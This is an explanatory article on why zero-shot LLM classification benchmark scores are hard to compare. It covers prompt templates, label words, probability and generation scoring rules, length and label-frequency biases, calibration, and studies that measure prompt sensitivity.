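# Why prompt wording and inconsistent protocols make zero-shot LLM benchmark results hard to compare

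## What is a zero-shot classification score made of?

Zero-shot text classification uses a language model to sort texts into classes without giving it any labeled examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt (the text a user gives the model). The user supplies a text and the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a movie review, and reads one label off the model's output. If the prompt also includes a few solved examples, the setting is called few-shot. Zero-shot classification is attractive because it avoids the cost of labeling data. The older method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on the task itself. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples per task.

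Researchers measure a model's zero-shot performance by running it on a benchmark, which combines a fixed set of texts that people have already labeled with a way of turning the model's answers into a number. A result such as "85% zero-shot accuracy" depends on both the model and the protocol, which is everything the evaluator fixed before the run, though it is easy to mistake the result for a property of the model alone.

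Even the meaning of "zero-shot" varies between papers. In *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) put one example per label into some of their prompts and still called the setup zero-shot because they had not fine-tuned the model. Brown and colleagues define the term by the number of examples in the prompt, so under their definitions this setup is few-shot.

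### Tokens, logits and two kinds of model

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the logit, which is higher the better that token fits as the next one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

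If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so most of them have a probability near zero at each step. To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and makes the pick more random.

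A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it continues documents. If a prompt asks whether a review is positive, another question may be as natural a continuation as an answer. An instruction-tuned model is further trained on instructions paired with suitable responses, and it usually answers. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recalls that evaluators gave base models three to eight or more solved examples to give them a pattern to continue. Zero-shot prompts became the norm for tuned models only by early 2025. Developers often release both kinds of model under nearly the same name.

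### One review through the pipeline

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses the one-line review "Horrific movie, don't see it." as an example. The task is SST-2, a standard set of movie-review sentences, each either positive or negative.

The evaluator first chooses which items to test the model on. Most datasets are divided into splits for training, validation and testing. Brown and colleagues used the test split where its labels were public and the validation split in most other cases. Mu and colleagues drew their own random 20% sample from each dataset.

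The review then goes into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for each item. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty templates for SST-2, any of which a competent evaluator could pick. Ten consist of the review, a line break, and the opening of a sentence, such as "All in all, the film was". The other ten give an instruction, such as "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive", followed by the review and the word "Sentiment:".

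The next component is the set of label verbalizers, the words that stand for the classes. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) defines a verbalizer as a function that maps each label to a different word in the model's vocabulary. The obvious pair here is "positive" and "negative". Zhao and colleagues also tried good/bad, liked/hated, Yes/No, True/False and 5/0. Other evaluators use whole sentences. In *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 classification datasets, Aarab (2026) uses a statement about the overall sentiment of the product review that ends with the label.

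The model's vocabulary can interfere with this step. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) used the labels "Pos" and "Neg" for Llama 2 because the model had no single token for "Positive" or "Negative". "Neg" existed only as a token beginning with a space, and without that space the negative label scored zero on every review.

The evaluator also chooses settings for the model call. Instruction-tuned models are trained with special markers around the user's message, which the evaluator can include or leave out. Long inputs may need to be truncated. If the model generates an answer, the evaluator has to set the temperature and the maximum length. Mu and colleagues chose low temperatures after finding that high ones gave poor classifications.

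A scoring rule turns the model's output into a label, and there are two main families of rules. Probability scoring compares the probabilities of the label words immediately after the prompt's last token and picks the more probable one (variants and formulas come later). Generation scoring has the model generate text, then searches that text for a label. In the version that Pecher and colleagues used, the model generates up to 50 tokens, and an answer that contains neither label, or both, counts as a failure.

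The two rules can give very different results from the same model and the same prompts. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, the ten terse templates averaged 69.2% accuracy on SST-2 by probability scoring and 4.1% by generation scoring. Guessing would get about 50%. The generation score was so low because the model mostly kept writing about the film without using either label word, not because it got the sentiment backwards. The 69.2% also needs some care. Under these templates, "positive" had an average probability of about 1.9% and "negative" about 0.6%, so the rule compared two small probabilities while nearly all of the probability lay on other tokens.

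With the instructive templates, the same base model scored 85.4% when its answers were chosen by probability and 72.7% when it generated them. The instruction-tuned version scored 91.3% with instructive templates and generated answers.

These choices also interact. When Pecher and colleagues added the chat markers to the terse prompts of the tuned Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 78.3% under probability scoring but rose from 14.2% to 25.6% under generation scoring. The effect of the markers depends on the scoring rule, so no single correction can account for it.

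How many protocols are there, then, for one instruction-tuned model on this one dataset? A cautious count allows two splits (validation or test), the twenty printed templates, and two pairs of label words, positive/negative and good/bad, which fit nearly all of the templates with small edits. The chat markers are present or absent, which makes two more. Count three scoring rules: probability, generation with unreadable answers marked wrong, and generation with unreadable answers left out. That gives

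2 × 20 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 480

protocols, and a paper could truthfully describe any of them as "zero-shot accuracy on SST-2". Many of the 480 would produce similar scores. But the phrase does not tell the reader which one the evaluator ran, and the count leaves out temperature, answer length, truncation and every template that nobody happened to print.

### Accuracy and macro F1

The last step is the metric, which summarizes the predicted labels as one number. Accuracy is the share of items labeled correctly. It is easy to understand, but it misleads when one class is much larger than the others.

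Suppose 90 of 100 items belong to one class and 10 to another, and a classifier always answers with the larger class. Its accuracy is 90%, but its macro F1, the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, is only about 0.47. For each class, precision (P) is the share of the classifier's answers of that class that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the class's true members that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). For the larger class, precision is 0.9 and recall is 1, so F1 is 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95. The classifier finds no members of the smaller class, so that class's F1 is 0.

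A second classifier gets 80 of the 90 right and 8 of the 10. Its accuracy is 88%, two points lower than that of the classifier that doesn't use the text, but its macro F1 is about 0.75.

Real datasets are this lopsided. One of the tasks that Mu and colleagues ran asks whether a tweet is bragging. It has 781 bragging tweets and 5,915 others, so a program that always answers "not bragging" gets 88% accuracy. For this reason, they report both accuracy and macro F1. Aarab uses macro F1 as the main metric and lists accuracy beside it. In that table, the ranking of two embedding models, which turn texts and labels into vectors and pick the nearest label, depends on the metric. Qwen3-Embedding-8B trails e5-base-v2 on average macro F1, 0.59 to 0.60, but leads it on average accuracy, 0.64 to 0.62. On a balanced set like SST-2, the two metrics are usually close if the model's errors aren't concentrated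 in one class.

### How the practice arose

Classifying without labeled examples is older than large language models. A 2008 method called "dataless classification" mapped texts and label names into a common space built from Wikipedia and picked the closest label. The modern form of the task dates from Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*. They recast it as textual entailment, the problem of deciding whether one sentence follows from another: the text is the premise, a sentence such as "this text is about sports" is the hypothesis, and a model trained on general entailment data judges each label in turn. (Descendants of this method still compete with large language models.)

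Yin and colleagues also complained that earlier work used different datasets and setups, which made fair comparison hard. One study of intent detection let the system choose only among classes absent from its training, which is easier than choosing among all classes. Their own results include an early example of sensitivity to wording. Accuracy on a ten-topic task fell from 44.9% to 14.5% for one of their models when they filled the hypothesis with a label's dictionary definition instead of its name.

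Before GPT-3 in 2020, the standard way to evaluate a pretrained language model was to fine-tune it on part of the task's data, according to *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). Brown and colleagues instead left the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 unchanged and put the task into the prompt. For classification, they gave the options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

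Brown and colleagues used short prompts to test GPT-3. For a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the prompt was the passage, the word "question:", the question, and "answer:", with no instruction and no hint that the answer should be yes or no. Some other tasks did get a closing "True or False?". This format is enough when a few dozen solved examples precede it, because they show what belongs after "answer:". Without examples, it gives the model very little indication of what to write. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person may need an example to understand the expected format. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* soon reported that simple zero-shot prompts could match or beat the few-shot ones, which suggests that part of GPT-3's zero-shot weakness lay in the prompts.

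Researchers kept using the terse style anyway. Zhao and colleagues used it for several of their classification tasks in 2021, and Pecher and colleagues list later studies, up to 2025, whose prompts contain no task description or instructions. Much of this is probably ordinary scientific caution, since researchers who claim that a new method beats an old one have to test it on the old one's prompts. As a result, a good part of the literature on how fragile zero-shot scores are uses prompts written for a base model with examples in the prompt.

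### What a comparison of two scores needs

Most readers of a benchmark want to know whether model A is better than model B. They can judge this from two scores only if both come from the same protocol and the same task, meaning the same items and the same set of possible labels. Going by the Llama figures above, a paper that tested the base model with instructive templates would have reported a score 16 points higher than a paper that tested the same model with terse ones, even if both used probability scoring.

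The difference also has to exceed the noise. Some noise comes from running the model, since written answers generated at a temperature above zero change from run to run. Probability scoring involves no random draws. Lambert reports standard deviations between 0.22 and 1.48 points on most of the benchmarks used to develop the Olmo 3 models, and advises treating a gap of about one point between scores announced by two developers as noise.

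A score also varies because the test has a finite number of items. A model with a true accuracy of 85%, tested on 1,000 randomly drawn items, has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1000), or about 1.1 points. For two such models tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a gap below roughly 3 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same items and comparing them item by item usually shrinks that margin, because the hard items are often hard for both. More items and more reruns shrink it further, but they only make the score under the chosen template more precise and don't show how the model would score under other templates.

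## How far does a score move when only the prompt's wording or layout changes?

An evaluator can find out how a model would score under other templates only by running them. Several research groups have done this on a large scale, changing the prompt while keeping the model and the test items fixed. They report effects ranging from less than 1 accuracy point to 98. Differences in the kind of change they made explain much of this disagreement.

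A layout change alters punctuation, spacing, capitalization or numbering style, such as changing "Answer:" to "ANSWER -". A paraphrase rewords the request. An addition gives the model new information, such as a definition of each class. Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" loosely for all three, but only layout changes and paraphrases leave the request the same. A model that scores higher after class definitions are added is responding to the new information as a human annotator would.

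### Layout

Nearly all later work on layout cites an experiment in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which uses a small grammar to generate prompt formats. The grammar's basic unit is a field, made up of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a gap for the text. Other rules join fields together and number the answer options. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors ("Passage" can't become "Text"), so they can differ only in capitals, separators, spacing and numbering style.

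"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" measured sensitivity by the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus the accuracy of the worst. It tested six models (Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon 7B, and GPT-3.5) on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with 1,000 items each. Every prompt contained an instruction and one or five solved examples, so all the tests were few-shot.

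With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The usually quoted figure of 76 points, on Llama 2 13B, is the extreme case, but a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting.

Some of the changes behind these numbers are tiny. One task asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains. Accuracy was 4.3% when a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% when a space replaced the colon. Guessing among four equally common classes would give 25%, so 4.3% suggests the colon format pushed the model toward particular wrong labels. On another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

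Ten formats are a small sample of what the grammar can produce, and testing many more is expensive. Running 320 formats on 1,000 items takes 320,000 model calls per task. Sclar and colleagues therefore treated the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. For each format, the program keeps a count of right and wrong answers so far, and turns the count into a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy:

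θ ~ Beta(α + right answers, β + wrong answers),

where α and β encode a prior guess. At each step the program draws one value of θ for every format, runs the format with the highest draw on a new batch of items, and updates its count. Bad formats soon stop getting calls. After half the budget the program starts picking the lowest draw instead, to find the worst format. With 51,200 calls, the best and worst formats that this method picked had a spread within 1 point of the true spread across all 320 formats, while dividing the calls evenly among formats came within 4.

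With 320 formats and 40,000 calls per task, the median spread for Llama 2 70B was 17.1 points and the maximum 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI didn't expose the full probabilities and GPT-3.5 had to be scored on its written answers.

The spread is also an awkward statistic because it depends on how many formats an evaluator tests. Adding formats can never reduce it, and Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The spread also ignores every format except the best and the worst. Nine formats at 80% and one at 30% have the same spread as ten formats spaced evenly between those values, but an evaluator who picks a format at random is much more likely to get a score well below 80% in the second case.

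Evaluators apparently couldn't learn from this data which layouts are good. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each a small change from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about 33% of cases, which is what randomly shuffled scores would give. Formats that suited one model also often didn't suit another, so using the same format for every model doesn't remove the problem, and the choice of format can change which model scores higher.

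*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether known remedies reduce the spread. It used 52 tasks from the same collection, ten formats per task and eight open models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts were again few-shot, with two solved examples. Batch calibration was the most successful remedy. It computes each label's average log-probability over a batch of items and subtracts this average before choosing a label, which reduces the effect of a format that inflates one label across all items. It significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. But the subtraction assumes that the classes are about equally common, and batch calibration's performance dropped most when the researchers rebuilt the datasets so that one class made up 90% of the items.

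Averaging the label probabilities over several formats reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, since one bad format can worsen the average. Fine-tuning on examples in many formats gave the highest accuracy but reduced the spread on only one model, which is a little surprising because training on varied formats is the obvious remedy.

In the same experiments, the effect of layout depended heavily on the scoring rule. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats averaged about 16 points when the generated answer had to match the label exactly, and about 1.5 points when the evaluators compared label probabilities. The other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. So changing the layout often seems to affect how a model writes its answer more than which label it favors.

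### Paraphrase

In 2025, Habba, Arviv and colleagues, in *DOVE*, varied wording and layout together. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and built every combination of 13 instruction phrasings, 6 ways of numbering the options, 7 separators between options, 6 option orders, and either zero or five solved examples. That makes

13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 6,552

prompts per question. With 7,800 questions and five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (three Llamas, an OLMo and a Mistral), the total comes to about 250 million outputs, all of them public. To score an output, they picked the option whose meaning was closest to what the model had written.

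In their most dramatic result, the OLMo model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. But one of the six option orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would get 100% with that order and close to 0% with an order that always put the correct answer elsewhere. The range probably reflects a preference for a position more than confusion about wording. Each accuracy is also based on only 100 questions, and the highest and lowest of thousands of such scores will be far apart even if the typical prompt is fine.

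Averaging each phrasing's scores over all the other settings gives a better measure of the effect of wording. For Mistral, the average scores of the best and worst phrasings differed by 8 points. Each average covers 504 combinations of the other settings, so luck explains little of the gap. The effect of paraphrasing alone may be smaller than 8 points, because at least one phrasing names the subject of the questions and others don't.

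Each of the other dimensions (numbering, separators, option order and solved examples) changed the average scores. The best choice differed between models. OLMo scored highest when Greek letters marked the options, while for Mistral they ranked third. Solved examples narrowed the range of scores, but it still exceeded 20 points on every dataset that Habba and colleagues plotted with examples in the prompt. If examples also narrow the range for older models, Sclar and colleagues' few-shot spreads would understate how much those models' scores vary without examples.

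Habba and colleagues also found an efficient way to choose a prompt. Choosing each element, such as the phrasing or the numbering, separately by its average score worked better than choosing the single best prompt seen so far. I think this is compatible with the finding that layout effects follow no pattern if each choice has a small average effect and a larger effect that depends on the rest of the prompt.

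### Equal scores, different answers

Accuracy can hide prompt sensitivity as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a model classifies ten reviews, five positive and five negative, under two prompts that ask for the same thing:

| Review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Prompt A | − | − | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
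| Prompt B | + | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | − |

Both prompts produce seven correct labels out of ten, so the spread is zero. Macro F1 is also the same, about 0.70. But the labels differ on six reviews (1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8), so anyone who used them to decide which customers to call would get a different list from each prompt.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed a score that catches this. For one item and *n* prompts, let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer under prompt *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The item's score is the average difference over all pairs of prompts:

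*S* = Σ |*Y*ᵢ − *Y*ⱼ| / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2), summed over pairs *i* < *j*.

The PromptSensiScore is the mean of *S* over the dataset. The example has only one pair of prompts, which give different results on six of the ten items, so the score is 0.6. Zhuo and colleagues regard any score below 0.1 as robust. They tested eight open models with 12 prompts each on four datasets, three of them zero-shot. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive, but sensitivity didn't always fall with size, since the 7, 14 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen1.5 were about equally sensitive. Adding solved examples reduced sensitivity, and going from none to one reduced it most.

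This score needs to know the right answers, and it doesn't register a switch from one wrong label to another. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, defined a measure of sensitivity without those limits. They first average the model's label probabilities for item *x* over *Q* rephrasings ρ of the prompt:

*p̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*Q*) Σ *p*(*y*|*x*, ρᵢ).

If each prompt yields just one label, this is the share of prompts that yield label *y*. Sensitivity is the entropy of this distribution, scaled to run from 0 to 1 for *C* classes:

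*S*(*x*) = −Σ *p̄*(*y*|*x*) ln *p̄*(*y*|*x*) / ln *C*.

Sensitivity is 0 if every prompt gives the same label and 1 if the labels split evenly. On a six-class task, an item that gets one label from 27 of 30 prompts and a second label from the other three has a sensitivity of about 0.18. In the review example, the six disputed reviews each score 1 and the other four score 0, so the average is again 0.6.

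Their second measure, consistency, compares two items *x* and *x*′ that truly belong to the same class:

consistency(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − ½ Σ |*p̄*(*c*|*x*) − *p̄*(*c*|*x*′)|, summed over classes *c*.

A class's consistency is the average over all pairs of its items. Two disputed positive reviews both have a half-and-half distribution, so their consistency is 1. A disputed review and a stable one have a consistency of 0.5. Both classes in the example have a consistency of 0.76, counting each item's pairing with itself as the formula does. When sensitivity and consistency are both high, rewording affects the whole class in the same way, which suggests the prompt is the problem. When sensitivity is high but consistency is low, different items go wrong under different wordings, and a better prompt may not help much.

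Errica and colleagues tested 30 rephrasings of the task description on five classification datasets. Rewording noticeably affected Llama 3 70B on TREC, where the model sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for. Its sensitivity was 0.13, its consistency 0.69 and its average F1 0.85. Rewording barely affected the same model on DBPedia, which has 14 topic classes, where its sensitivity was only 0.02.

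### Added information

The TREC results also show that leaving information out of a prompt can make a model more sensitive to its wording. The ten questions with the highest sensitivity all asked for dates, such as when the telephone was invented. The benchmark labels these "Number", which isn't obvious, and the original prompt didn't include this rule. When Errica and colleagues added it in one sentence, correct answers across the ten questions and 30 rephrasings rose from 152 of 300 to 259. They chose the sentence after looking at the test questions, so the gain isn't a fair estimate of how much such a fix would help on new data. But it does show that without the rule, rephrasing the prompt had been changing which label the model chose for dates.

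More detailed prompts don't always help. When Errica and colleagues described each class at length, Mixtral's sensitivity on CB, a three-class inference task, fell from 0.20 to 0.01, but Llama 3's sensitivity on DBPedia rose from 0.02 to 0.06 and its F1 dropped from 0.95 to 0.74.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) separated the information in a prompt from its presentation. They used codebooks, the instructions that researchers write for human annotators, from three studies in experimental economics. One task is to decide whether a chat message contains a promise (1,494 items). The other two ask how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows, on scales of 0 to 3 (493 items) and 0 to 5 (851 items). They gave each model either a minimal prompt, with one line about the categories, or the full codebook, and varied the layout and wording of both.

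For GPT 5.4, the full codebook raised zero-shot accuracy from 47.4% to 81.3% on the shorter reasoning scale and from 49.6% to 81.0% on the longer one. On promises it made almost no difference (73.2% against 74.2%), presumably because a model can identify a promise without a definition, and Qwen 3.5 397B lost about 4 points. The gains of more than 30 points on the reasoning scales are far larger than any effect of layout or paraphrase on a model of this class, but they are a different kind of effect, because the minimal prompt never explained what the levels meant. A similar difference in explanation partly accounts for the 16-point gap between terse and instructive sentiment templates for the base Llama 3.1.

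### The newest models

The large models of 2025 and 2026 are much less sensitive to layout than the small open ones, but their scores still move. On ten of their tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues found an average spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On single tasks, the spreads for the two large models reached 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

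Those prompts contained two solved examples. For zero-shot prompts, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For each kind of change they took the version that hurt most and recorded the drop from the original score. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drops in points were:

| Model | Typos and other word damage | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added personas, emotional phrases or context | Paraphrase |
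|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest drops for the two commercial models come from typos, missing words and broken spacing. These damage the question itself, so the drops don't show the effect of an evaluator's choice of template. Human and model judges found that the damaged questions nearly always kept the information needed to answer them, but they could still be harder to read. Of the changes tested, padding is the closest to a layout change, and it lowers both commercial models' scores by less than 2 points.

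Paraphrasing the questions barely changes scores except for GPT-5, whose score changes by 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once and report the worst of several versions, which somewhat inflates every figure in the table. This may explain part of the GPT-5 result, though probably not most of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer, which would hide a real drop in scores from rewording.

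They also divide the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts. If a model answers item *i* correctly under a share *q*ᵢ of the prompt versions, then

total variance = variance of *q*ᵢ across items + average of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ).

The first term reflects stable differences in difficulty, and the second reflects answers that flip. With many prompts, the second term is half of the PromptSensiScore. Flips make up roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. When accuracy is high, the total variance is small, so even a large share can mean few flips. A model with 90% accuracy has a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If a quarter of that comes from flips, the model's answers to two randomly chosen versions of a question would differ in correctness about 4.5% of the time.

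Çelebi and Penczynski tested the newest models in any of these experiments, large and small versions of GPT 5.4 and Qwen 3.5. They paraphrased prompts by translating them into Turkish or German and back, which changed zero-shot accuracy by less than 1 point on every model. They also compared a layout with headings and bullet lists to four plainer layouts of the same text. With minimal prompts, 12 of 48 comparisons showed a significant difference, six of them on the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B. With the full codebook, only 2 of 48 did. The significant effects went in both directions, so no layout was reliably better.

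Çelebi and Penczynski describe GPT 5.4 as unaffected by such surface changes, but 3 of its 12 layout comparisons were significant with the minimal prompt and 1 of 12 with the full one. At their threshold of *p* < 0.001, chance alone would almost never produce any. A threshold this strict can also miss moderate effects. In the smallest task, which has 493 messages, two layouts that differ in correctness on 8% of messages need accuracies about 4 points apart to count as significant. The test sets also contain only messages on which two human annotators agreed, which removes many of the borderline cases where a prompt is most likely to change the answer.

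## What biases enter when the label is read from the model's probabilities?

Seleznyov and colleagues found that comparing label probabilities gives steadier scores across layouts than reading written answers, but those scores can still be biased. A rule that compares probabilities may favor short labels, common words, the letter A or famous names, regardless of the item's content. Researchers have proposed corrections for all of these biases, but each correction is in effect a new scoring rule with its own assumptions.

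### Five scoring rules

If every label is a single token, the evaluator can compare the labels' probabilities directly. Many class names and most multiple-choice answers take several tokens. The model gives probabilities only for the next token, so the software feeds it the option one token at a time and adds up the logarithms. For a prompt *x* and an option *a* with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the sum is

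*S*(*a*) = Σ log *p*(*a*ⱼ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ⱼ₋₁).

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model would continue the prompt with exactly that option. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes three alternatives (EleutherAI is a research group that maintains a widely used open-source harness):

- per token: *S*(*a*) / *m*
- per character: *S*(*a*) / *c*, where *c* is the option's length in characters
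- ratio: *S*(*a*) − log *P*(*a* | *x*₀), where *x*₀ is a prompt without the item

The difference between the two log probabilities is the logarithm of their ratio, which measures how many times more probable the option is with the item than with *x*₀. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) allows *x*₀ to be an empty string or a stub such as "Answer:".

These rules all score the option's text. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator scores only the letter:

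*L*(*a*) = log *p*(letter of *a* | *x* with all options listed).

An invented example shows how the rules disagree. Asked how plants get their sugar, a model gives "photosynthesis" a log-probability of −4.0 over two tokens and "they take it from soil" −7.5 over five. Without the question, the log-probabilities are −10.0 and −15.5. When the prompt lists both options, their letters have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3.

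| Rule | "photosynthesis" | "they take it from soil" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4.0 | −7.5 | photosynthesis |
| Per token | −2.0 | −1.5 | soil |
| Per character (14 and 22) | −0.29 | −0.34 | photosynthesis |
| Ratio | 6.0 | 8.0 | soil |
| Letter | −0.5 | −1.2 | photosynthesis |

Averaging the log-probabilities per token selects a different answer than summing them. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead restores the original choice, because "photosynthesis" has 14 characters but only two tokens.

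EleutherAI leaves the per-token average out of its harness because the average depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two models could give every string the same probability but get different per-token scores because they split the strings differently. The harness reports results based on the plain sum as "acc" and results based on the sum divided by bytes as "acc_norm". *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, notes that a byte is nearly always one character in English.

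On real benchmarks, the choice of rule can matter more than most changes of layout. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, ran GPT-3 without solved examples on 16 sets of questions. Some of the accuracies for the 175-billion-parameter version, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Sum | Per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
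| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| TREC (question types) | 47.2 | 25.4 | 58.4 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 63.6 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| AG News (topics) | 75.4 | 75.4 | 74.7 |

The gap between the best and worst rule is 24 points on HellaSwag and 33 on TREC, but less than 1 point on AG News. No rule is best on every dataset. Brown and colleagues used the per-token average for most GPT-3 tasks and the ratio for three. According to EleutherAI, the only reason they gave for using the ratio was that it improved performance.

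### Length

Every extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number no greater than 1, so summed log-probability tends to favor short options. Dividing by length removes this tendency only if log-probability falls in proportion to length. It often doesn't, perhaps because the later words of an answer are easier to predict than the first. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length frequently overcorrects and favors long answers. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that log-probability on HellaSwag still correlates with length after dividing by byte count.

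Oostermeijer's alternative, "Bayesian accuracy", explicitly assumes how likely answers of each length are and computes each option's probability given that assumption. It needs no extra model runs and had less length bias than either the sum or the normalized score across the benchmarks tested. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that measuring length in characters often worked better than using tokens on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but not for every training method.

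Length correction can do harm when the labels are class names. Take a topic classifier with the labels "World" (5 characters) and "Technology" (10). If "World" has a log-probability of −2.0, its score per character is −0.4. "Technology" gets the same score with a log-probability of −4.0, even though it is then about seven times less probable. The length of a class name is unrelated to the article's topic, so dividing by it adds a bias toward "Technology". *OLMES* (2024), an evaluation standard, reports a case of this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Dividing by the number of characters slightly improved some models' scores there because "yes" happens to be one character longer than "no".

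Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by token count works as well as it does on HellaSwag because it partly imitates the ratio. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so an option's token count gives a crude estimate of how improbable it is without the question.

### Common labels

A language model gives common words more probability than rare ones, so it also tends to favor labels with common names. On DBPedia, whose topic classes are equally common, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the classes, how often the model chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the label's name appeared on the web.

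A model biased toward one label may still distinguish the classes well. With one sentiment prompt, many negative reviews led GPT-3 to give "positive" more than half of the two labels' combined probability. Zhao and colleagues calculated that raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy on the validation set. But finding that cutoff requires labeled reviews, which a zero-shot evaluator doesn't have.

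Their substitute, contextual calibration, estimates the preference by putting an input without content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, into the template. The corrected score of label *y* is

*p*(*y* | review) / *p*(*y* | content-free input).

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.010 and "negative" 0.006 on a review. Without correction, the label is "positive". On an empty input, the same template gives 0.020 and 0.005. The corrected scores are

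- positive: 0.010 / 0.020 = 0.5
- negative: 0.006 / 0.005 = 1.2

and the label becomes "negative". The review halved the probability of "positive" and raised that of "negative" by a fifth, which is fair evidence that it is negative. Zhao and colleagues first rescale the label probabilities so that they add up to 1, which doesn't affect the choice.

In zero-shot tests of the largest GPT-3 model, calibration raised accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia and from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News. It added only 4 points on SST-2 and nothing on RTE, a two-class entailment task.

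The method assumes that the labels should be equally likely when there is no text to judge. If 80% of the reviews are positive, the evaluator should weight the corrected scores by the class shares. That gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "positive" and 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 for "negative", so the label changes back to "positive". On a dataset with very unequal classes, calibration can therefore lower accuracy even when it measures the model's label bias perfectly.

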